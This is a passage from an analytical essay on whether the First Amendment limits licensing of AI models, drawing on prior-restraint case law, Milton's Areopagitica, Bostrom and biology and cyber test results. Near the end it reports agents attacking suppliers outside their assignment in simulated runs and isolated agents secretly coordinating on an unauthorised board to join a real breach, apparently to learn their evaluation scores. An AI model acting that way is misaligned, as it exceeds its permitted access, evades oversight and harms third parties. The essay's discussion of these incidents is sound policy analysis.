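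Licensing officials have more freedom when they do not judge content. Dallas licensed sexually oriented businesses by checking the owners and premises. The lead opinion in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) required a deadline for decisions and access to a court, but did not require the city to start the lawsuit. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events of more than 50 people, went further and dropped the *Freedman* rules for content-neutral permits. Chicago still needed standards definite enough for a judge to check. It had 28 days to decide and had to explain a refusal.

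These cases seem to favour licensing the company rather than each model, as Jayapal's charters mainly would. But *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) cites a 1945 case that counts against licensing companies. R. J. Thomas, a union leader, had addressed oil workers in Texas without the licence that the state required of organisers. The Court sided with him, even though officials had little power to refuse the licence and did not review speeches.

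A review can also be a prior restraint even if the government calls it voluntary. In the 1950s, a Rhode Island commission began sending book distributors lists of titles it disliked. It could not ban anything, but it mentioned prosecution, and police visited the distributors afterward. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court treated this as a prior restraint. OpenAI might have made a similar argument about the request to hold back GPT-5.6, but it would have had to show that officials threatened it and did not merely persuade it.

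### Algorithms and weights

The source code cases are the best guide to how courts might treat training algorithms. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, holding that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be speech. It also found that the licence rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because officials could refuse on broad grounds of national security, could wait indefinitely once a case went to the president, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. Anthropic could have raised much the same objections in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export rules to suspend its models.

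*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, because the judges withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor's encryption programs, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that code also makes a machine do something, and that courts should consider this function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

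*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, since engineers write them down and discuss them, but probably does not protect model weights. Nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks, and Mark compares weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, on which the *Bernstein* court gave no opinion. The comparison is reasonable but not conclusive, because a film on a disc is also a string of numbers that only a machine can read, and the First Amendment protects films. However, a disc always plays the film its director made, whereas a model's output depends on what the user asks for.

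Developers can also argue that a model's weights record expressive choices, even if people can't read the weights. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* says that choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and writing its instructions are expressive choices.

### Outputs

Courts have said more about AI models' outputs than about other parts of the question, but they have decided little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that Judge Anne Conway said in May 2025 that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage". She did not rule that the output was unprotected, and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Akin's *District Court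 Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that the case settled without a definitive answer.

In August 2026 another federal judge, Edward Davila, refused to block a California law that restricts personalised social media feeds for children. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* explains that he saw such a feed as a mirror of the user's interests, not the platform's own speech. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that this reasoning protects a platform when it blocks a post but not when it recommends one. The case was not about generative AI, but a government could argue that a chatbot also mostly gives users what they ask for. Developers would answer with *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court compared social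 media companies that curate feeds to newspaper editors.

Most people who want the First Amendment to protect AI outputs appeal to the rights of readers. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in an article introduced by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, accept that programs have no rights but argue that their users do. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, agrees and cites the case of Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who was refused a US visa. Mandel had no right to enter the country, but in 1972 the Supreme Court recognised that American academics had a First Amendment interest in hearing him. The government still won, so Barthold leaves the case off his own list of cases. Salib (2024) argues instead that AI outputs are not protected speech, and warns that protecting them could have dire consequences for safety laws.

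Some outputs are meant to be carried out rather than read. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a company sold software that told customers when to trade currency futures. An appeals court let the government require the company to register, because customers were supposed to follow the signals mechanically. A command that an AI agent sends to a hospital's network is even further from ordinary speech. Sunstein concludes that the government can stop an AI system operating on its own.

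Liability and disclosure laws, two alternatives to licensing, also raise First Amendment questions. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court refused to hold the publisher liable because it feared that authors would stop writing on practical subjects. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* that the plaintiff in one of them alleges ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University. Disclosure laws such as California's compel companies to speak, and Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that this may also be unconstitutional.

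### Releasing a model and publishing a bomb design

Publishing weights might count as speech even if the weights themselves do not, since *Lovell* protects circulation. But courts have limited the release of useful code. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order to remove it from a magazine's website, because anyone who downloaded it could run it. The government could make the same argument about weights.

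A ban on Chinese models would raise a separate question about foreign speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The mail held back in that case was a copy of *Peking Review*. Sixty years later, the Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government's main concern was China's access to users' data. An import ban would therefore be easier to defend if it were aimed at spying or sabotage than at the content of Chinese models' output.

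The leading case on dangerous technical knowledge is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government asked Judge Robert Warren to block publication under the Atomic Energy Act. In 1971, when the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, Justice Potter Stewart had written that the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren believed that Morland's technical details met this standard, although the article did not give full instructions for building a bomb. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he would not risk a mistake that could end in nuclear war.

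Judge Warren blocked the article in March 1979. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so *Progressive* is weak authority. Warren also had a statute that defined the restricted information in advance, and everybody knew that hydrogen bombs worked. Mark, writing in 2025, thought the government had no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power. The breach at Hugging Face has since given it better evidence about cyberattacks, though nothing on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

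### Three views of AI regulation

Sunstein sorts restrictions into three kinds. A viewpoint-based law, such as a ban on AI criticism of the president, is almost certain to fail. A content-based law that takes no side, such as a ban on AI discussing foreign policy, faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than it needs to. Courts often uphold content-neutral laws, which must serve a significant interest, be reasonably well targeted and leave people other ways to communicate.

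Mark applies these categories to model licensing. He thinks a licence based on content-neutral safety tests could be constitutional because they check for dangerous conduct rather than opinions. He admits that judges may consider tests of written answers content-based, and that training a model to pass could change what it says on other subjects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hosted the project, calls the paper a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

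Barthold, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that most current proposals are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Inserra (2024) gives a similar warning for the Cato Institute in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, and The Regulatory Review's *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025) also sees AI restrictions as content-based. Barthold mainly objects to bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. California's new chatbot law, which limits how much a chatbot may flatter a child, is of this type. Barthold could be right about such laws and Mark about capability tests, but they would disagree about a test that measures what a model can do by grading what it writes.

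### A 30-day capability test

Suppose Congress requires anyone who wants to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to submit it first to a federal testing office. The office has 30 days to measure, using published thresholds, whether the model gives substantial help with breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. If the model stays below the thresholds, or the office misses its deadline, the developer can release it. If the model fails, the office must give written reasons and immediately ask a federal court to confirm the refusal, and the court has 30 days to rule. This law would resemble the American AI Security Act, with published thresholds and court review of refusals added.

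The cyber test has a good chance of counting as content-neutral, because testers put the model in a simulated network and check only whether it breaks in, not what it writes along the way.

The biological test is harder to defend because testers ask questions and grade the answers, which are dangerous because of the information they give a reader. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law aimed at a topic is content-based even if the legislature meant well, so the government would face strict scrutiny. It could easily show a compelling interest in preventing a biological attack, but it would also have to show that the test blocks no more than necessary. The test should therefore measure how much a model adds to what a user could find in a library or through a search engine.

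Mark thinks *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government. The Court let Congress bar Americans from giving designated terrorist groups even legal training for peaceful purposes. But it stressed that the law left independent speech alone and covered only help given to those groups or coordinated with them, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with a terrorist group.

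A developer would wait about 60 days at worst, less than the 74 that the Court allowed in the customs case. The thresholds limit the office's discretion, and a judge can examine secret test questions in private. The cyber test would probably survive a challenge, while a court could either uphold or strike down the biological test. Congress should write the two tests as separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

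If the office also had to refuse any model that shows political bias, officials would have to decide what an unbiased answer about abortion or immigration is. In *Moody*, as Civitas Institute explains, the Court found that states have no valid interest in changing the balance of speech on a private platform. The bias rule would therefore almost certainly fail, even with the deadline, the published thresholds and the judge, and even if the government argued that the rule takes no side. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without First Amendment protection for outputs, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

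Other single changes would also alter the result.

| Change to the original statute | Closest authority | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The office has no deadline | *Freedman*; *FW/PBS* | Probably invalid |
| The office can refuse any model "contrary to the national interest" | *Lakewood* | Invalid |
| The developer cannot get a court to review a refusal | *Freedman* | Invalid |
| The office must also approve research papers on training methods | Pentagon Papers; *Progressive* | Invalid except in extreme cases |
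| Congress bans all training above 10²⁶ FLOP, without any test | Sunstein's third category | Might be valid |

The last row covers flat bans and pauses, which Sunstein lists as examples of content-neutral rules. Surprisingly, this means a law that stops every large model might face an easier test in court than one that stops only the dangerous ones. The government would still have to justify the ban, but it could point out that people could still use existing models.

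Even a valid statute could work badly if the office had to change its thresholds by ordinary rule-making. By Mark's figures, a change could take up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and another review of up to 90 days. If both reviews ran their full length, that would be seven or eight months, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can exempt the office from some of these steps. Mark also expects courts to demand that Congress grant the licensing power explicitly, so a president could not safely create it by executive order.

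Few other legal systems have comparable case law on prior restraint. Germany's constitution forbids censorship, which its courts interpret as official review before publication, but the European Convention on Human Rights lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints closely but does not presume them invalid. A developer challenging a European Commission order under the AI Act would mostly have to argue that the order was disproportionate. To launch a public chatbot in China, a developer must already pass the kind of political test that American courts would reject.

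## Dangerous ideas and dangerous capabilities

American judges still cite John Milton against licensing, and the essayist Ashutosh Jogalekar has cited him against an AI bill. But Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644) defended books, which mostly affect the world by changing what readers believe. An AI model can also help a user attack a hospital's computers or grow a virus, whatever the user believes. Only some of Milton's arguments hold for such a model.

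### Milton's case against licensing

Milton addressed the Long Parliament, which had brought licensing back in June 1643. In its order, Parliament complained of "scandalous, seditious, libellous" papers and admitted that earlier orders had achieved little or nothing. Milton did not challenge the part of the order that protected the owners of copies. He spent several pages tracing licensing to the popes and the Inquisition, though he conceded that a bad inventor might still invent something good. His other arguments can be grouped into five.

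| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Truth beats falsehood when people can hear both; a licenser prevents some of these contests | Licensing delays the discovery of truth |
| Mixed books | The same books contain good and evil; a careful reader can profit even from a bad one | A ban on bad books also destroys good |
| Exercise | People learn to judge by meeting error and rejecting it | Licensing weakens readers' judgement |
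| Fallible licensers | The work needs rare ability, and able people will not do it for long | Licensers will make serious mistakes |
| Futility | Bad opinions and habits also spread through talk, songs and smuggled books | Licensing fails even on its own terms |

In his best-known line, Milton asked who ever saw truth lose "in a free and open encounter", but he expected its victory to take a long time. He compared truth to a body that someone had cut up and scattered, and thought people would still be collecting the pieces when Christ returned. He argued that new truths often looked less plausible than old errors, so a licenser was especially likely to ban them. He also called a man "a heretic in the truth" if he held a true belief only because his pastor said so.

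Milton argued that licensing books was futile, comparing the licenser to a man who tried to pen in crows by shutting his park gate. To protect public morals, he wrote, Parliament would also have to license music, dancing, clothes and conversation.

Milton still wanted to suppress some things. He excluded Catholicism from toleration because he thought it would destroy every other religion and the state's authority, and he said that no law could permit what was absolutely evil. He was mainly asking Parliament to tolerate smaller differences among Protestants. If a published book was found "mischievous and libellous", he recommended "the fire and the executioner", presumably meaning the public hangman, who burned condemned books. In 1651 he was the licenser of a government newsbook, *Mercurius Politicus*.

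Matthew Tindal, a lawyer and critic of the clergy, gave more weight to the reader's duty. *A letter to a member of Parliament*, an anonymous tract against restraining the press, is usually attributed to him, though one catalogue also lists Daniel Defoe. It was in print by 1698, when Gregory, a country clergyman, replied to it in *A modest plea for the due regulation of the press*. According to Gregory, the tract argued that God gave people reason as their only guide to the true religion. People cannot use reason to choose between opinions they have never seen, so a ruler who hides some opinions stops them from doing their duty. Anyone who thinks he has found the truth also owes it to his neighbours, and has as much right to tell them as to think it. Kazan notes that by 1704, when *Reasons against restraining the press* appeared, Tindal was describing the press as a sentinel that guarded civil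 and religious liberty.

### Belief and use

Suppose a model gives a user complete instructions for making a virus more infectious. Milton's contest between truth and falsehood would not reduce the danger, because the instructions are dangerous only if they are true. If the instructions contained errors, an expert who published a correction would make them more dangerous.

A heresy does harm only if readers accept it, which gives other people time to reply. The title of Barber's (2013) article on the disputes between Tindal and the clergy, *Why don't those lazy priests answer the book?*, refers to this remedy. A convert can also change his mind later. But someone can follow a recipe for a virus without being persuaded of anything, and arguing against it afterwards will not cure the people he infects.

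A model could also do great harm by helping only a few people, whereas a pamphlet had to persuade many readers to have much effect. Suppose 100 million people use a model and only ten of them want to start a pandemic. If each of the ten has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding without the model, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 percent. If the model raises each person's chance to 1 percent, the overall chance rises to almost 10 percent. Howard points out that most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use powerful models to create and to protect. The risk in this example is that high even if this is true of all but ten users.

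The difference isn't absolute. The tract that John Twyn was printing in 1663 justified rebellion, and it might have inspired an assassin even if only one person had read it. But it would have given that reader a motive, and he would still have had to find his own weapon. A model can supply much of the method to somebody who already has the motive.

Milton came closest to this problem when he discussed the books of magic that St Paul's converts burned at Ephesus. To people who believed in magic, these were instruction manuals. Milton argued that the converts had chosen to burn their own books, and that although they had practised the magic, someone else might have read the same books usefully. A security engineer could say the same about a guide to breaking into networks. But Milton's argument relied on readers using the books well, and a single reader who misused instructions for making a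 pathogen could start a pandemic.

Milton thought that the difficulty of some books offered some protection. He wrote that one could hardly find an ignorant man whom a Catholic book in English had converted unless a priest had explained it to him. A chatbot can explain a text, answer follow-up questions and help a reader work out why a step failed, so a text that is harmless in a beginner's hands may not be harmless when the beginner also has a model. Researchers can test how much difference this help makes to laboratory work.

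An AI agent can also do harm that no user wants. Milton called books "not absolutely dead things" and compared them to dragon's teeth that might spring up as armed men, but a book does harm only when people act on it.

### Which arguments still work

Milton's argument that virtue needs exercise fails for dangerous capabilities. He could not praise a "cloistered virtue" that had never met temptation, but the reader of a heretical book mainly risked his own soul, while someone who experiments with a pathogen risks other people's lives. Security staff do need practice against realistic attacks, but they can get it on a simulated network without harming anyone.

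Tindal's argument does not require access to recipes either. A voter deciding whether to support limits on virus research needs to know that such research could cause a pandemic, but seldom needs to know the method. The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, however. *The Progressive*'s editors, for example, insisted that the public needed to know how a hydrogen bomb worked.

The argument from mixed books is at least as strong for AI models. A model that can find a flaw in hospital software helps people who want to repair it as well as those who want to exploit it. Milton thought it pointless to restrain things "uncertainly and yet equally working to good and to evil". This description fits a general-purpose model quite well, so his argument is a good reason not to ban one outright, but it is a much weaker objection to blocking particular answers. A lesson on the immune system does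 far more good than harm, while detailed advice on spreading a virus through an airport has few innocent uses.

Milton's argument about licensers also applies to AI licensing. He argued that a good licenser had to be learned and judicious, but nobody like that would want to spend his days reading bad manuscripts, so the job would go to people who were ignorant, lazy or greedy. Testing AI models is more interesting work, but the people who can do it well can usually earn more from a developer.

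Still, developers can be wrong just as officials can, and if nobody else examines a model, its developer alone decides whether it is safe. Other writers could refute a false idea that a licenser wrongly passed, but a developer's mistake can have consequences that nobody can reverse. Fallibility is therefore a better argument for second opinions and appeals than for leaving the decision to the developer.

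*A Letter to a Member of Parliament*, published anonymously at Oxford in 1699, defended licensing, which Tindal's pamphlet of the same title opposed. It considered the objection that rulers who took charge of religion might suppress the true one by mistake. It replied that a ruler should inquire carefully and do his duty, and that if he still chose wrongly, God would preserve the truth by other means. AI regulators have no comparable assurance that their mistakes will be corrected.

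Milton's argument from futility works better for cyberattacks than for pathogens. Nobody could block all the other ways bad opinions reached the English, and an attacker whom one developer refuses may soon find a foreign open-weight model that will help. But someone who wants to build a virus also needs DNA, equipment and somewhere to work, and governments can regulate those. Howard uses this as an argument against licensing models. He would rather secure a machine such as a benchtop DNA printer than restrict the world's computers, and he expects AI to help find what needs protecting, since a model must be able to identify a weakness to exploit it. That is a good reason to secure the machines, but it only works if defenders look for the weaknesses before attackers do and fix them in time, and Howard admits that securing every such printer would be "a big job".

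### Dyson's experiments and Bostrom's urn

The physicist Freeman Dyson extended Milton's argument from books to experiments. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. The following February, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety precautions, with stricter ones for experiments they suspected were more dangerous.

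Dyson took part in Princeton's debate over this research, and returned to it in *The Future Needs Us!* (2003), an essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He thought Parliament's fear of books in 1644 had been reasonable, because books could get people killed. England was in the middle of a civil war, and a war partly about religion had devastated Germany. Milton had argued that the country should accept the risk anyway, and Dyson suggested reading him with "experiment" in place of "book".

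Milton wrote that the state should watch how books behave and "thereafter" punish them. Dyson stressed the word "thereafter", which he took to mean only after the books had done some damage. The rest of the pamphlet supports his reading, although in seventeenth-century English the word could also mean "accordingly".

Recombinant DNA research is a favourable example for him. It gave diabetics human insulin by 1982, and the feared epidemic never came. But the researchers had accepted a pause and then worked under rules set in advance, which the government relaxed as evidence of safety accumulated, so their success doesn't show that it would have been safe to wait for an accident before making rules. Punishment is also a poor remedy once an experiment has released a lethal virus.

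The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for treating some knowledge differently. In *Information Hazards* (2011), he defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One of his examples is the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen. Merely drawing attention to a danger can also be hazardous, because a would-be attacker may not have thought of it, so AI testers have reason to be careful about what they publish. Bostrom also lists "ideological" hazards, in which information does harm by combining with what people already believe. His category is therefore wider than instructions for causing harm and covers some of what the bishops feared.

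*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made the weapons at home from common materials. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, no city would have been safe for long. He hypothesises that continued invention will eventually produce a technology this dangerous, and that it will probably devastate civilisation unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

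One remedy Bostrom considers is surveillance of nearly everyone, although he recognises that a government could use it for tyranny. Milton thought the idea of regulating morals was absurd because doing it properly would mean supervising every song and conversation. Bostrom asks whether some future technology might make such supervision necessary, but he doesn't claim to know that it will. He could be right even though nobody has yet invented a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but his argument can't show that any particular AI model is one.

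### A sincere fear of catastrophe

Francis Gregory, the clergyman who replied to Tindal's tract, made an argument similar to Bostrom's. He agreed that printing had done great good, including for the Reformation. But he argued that a sword could kill the innocent as well as defend them, and that medicine could be fatal in ignorant hands. Since the press could also do harm, he concluded, someone should examine new books before publication. He thought most readers could not see through a clever heresy, and that it could harm them even if its author meant well, just as a doctor can kill a patient by mistake.

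For Gregory, this harm was as permanent as any a pandemic could cause. The title page of his pamphlet quotes St Augustine asking what death of the soul could be worse than the freedom to err. Gregory believed that a reader who died in heresy could not change his mind afterwards and would suffer for ever. So anyone who claims that people can undo the harm of a bad idea by answering it is assuming that Gregory was wrong about hell.

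This is the strongest reply to anyone who wants to license AI models because of what they might do. Gregory's argument would need little change if pathogens took the place of heresy. He was educated and apparently sincere, and the catastrophe he feared was, by his own beliefs, larger than any that an AI company has described. Milton made the same kind of mistake about Catholics. Parliament had removed most of the legal restrictions on them by 1829, and neither Protestantism nor the state was destroyed. Even Defoe, who had stood in the pillory for his writing, accepted some restraint. In *An Essay on the Regulation of the Press* (1704), he asked how the government should restrain books that led to atheism and heresy.

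A better case for licensing needs evidence that skeptics can check. Gregory had heard that the Socinians, who denied the Trinity, had already converted a considerable number of people. Somebody could have checked this by counting the converts, but that would not have shown that their souls were lost. The fear of civil war was more reasonable, because everyone could see a war, but Charles II had no way to separate the role of pamphlets in causing one from that of taxes, religious disputes and his father's decisions.

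By contrast, a sceptic can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a simulated network, and the result can show that the people who ran the test were wrong. The test also needs to measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Milton observed that people learnt bad behaviour "a thousand other ways" without books, so a ban on books would prevent little of it. Likewise, a model that recites what is already in a textbook adds little danger.

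### What tests and incidents have measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The main outcome was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks. It was 5.2 percent in the AI group and 6.6 percent in the other, which is not a statistically significant difference.

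These percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few, a rough calculation cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate, or that it lowered it. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn most beginners into virologists. It is weak evidence about trained scientists, and the models have improved a great deal since.

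Evidence about newer models comes mainly from their developers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Developers know their own models best, but outsiders cannot easily repeat their assessments. A new randomised trial with 2026 models would be more useful to a legislature than another statement of concern.

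The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. The best American models got through most of AISI's simulated break-in, although a real network with defenders would probably be harder. In September 2026 AISI also reported on its pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked software suppliers outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

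Something similar had already happened outside a simulation. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the breach of Hugging Face in July and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the evaluation would score them. No malicious user had asked for the break-in, so a rule that punishes only such users would not have applied.

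The breach was real, and investigators who had no part in causing it could examine the records. In that respect it is much better evidence than Gregory had. But the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation, so it is weaker evidence of how they would behave in ordinary office work. The breach was also not a catastrophe, and extrapolating from it to a disaster that kills thousands of people requires assumptions about which systems agents could reach and how quickly defenders would respond. The cyber evidence is enough to justify examining the most capable models before release, whether or not the law makes approval compulsory. For biology, the evidence is weaker and the possible harm greater, so the case for compulsory approval depends much more on how cautious a government wants to be.

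### When the same model answers political questions

People also ask these models about politics and religion. A government with the power to restrict a model's dangerous abilities could use that power to restrict ideas too, partly because some questions involve both.

If officials could order developers to block instructions for tampering with voting machines, a cautious developer might block the whole subject to avoid trouble. A voter who asked a chatbot whether the machines in the last election were secure might then not learn about known flaws, which would benefit officials who had bought bad machines. A filter on virology could similarly prevent a model from discussing whether a pandemic began in a laboratory. In both cases the public would lose information about the government's conduct, which Tindal wanted the press to guard.

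Milton feared this kind of expansion. He wrote that a state that began by fearing an unlicensed pamphlet would soon fear every unofficial religious meeting, and later all Christian meetings. He had some evidence, because several Presbyterian ministers who had wanted an open press while the bishops controlled it now supported licensing with themselves as the licensers. The designers of a power over AI models may care only about pathogens, but they cannot choose who will hold that power in ten years. China's approval test already covers political loyalty and privacy in the same bank of questions.

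Leaving models unlicensed does not guarantee Milton's open contest either. Howard warns that a company whose secret model handles most of the information people read and write could shape their beliefs and censor whatever it liked. Milton noted near the end of his pamphlet that rulers are more easily misinformed when a few people control printing. Officials who rely on a handful of models to summarise the news and draft their briefings could have the same problem.

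A legislature can limit the danger by requiring officials to explain every restriction without referring to what users might come to believe. Officials could restrict a model because it wrote a working attack on a hospital's network, but not because it reduces confidence in elections. The rule would be hard to follow if a model became good at persuading people to commit violence, because that harm would come through belief but could be as permanent as any other. Milton would probably have allowed the model's output and punished whoever was responsible for it afterwards. That would be too late for the victims, but the alternative is to let an official decide in advance which arguments are too persuasive for the public to hear.
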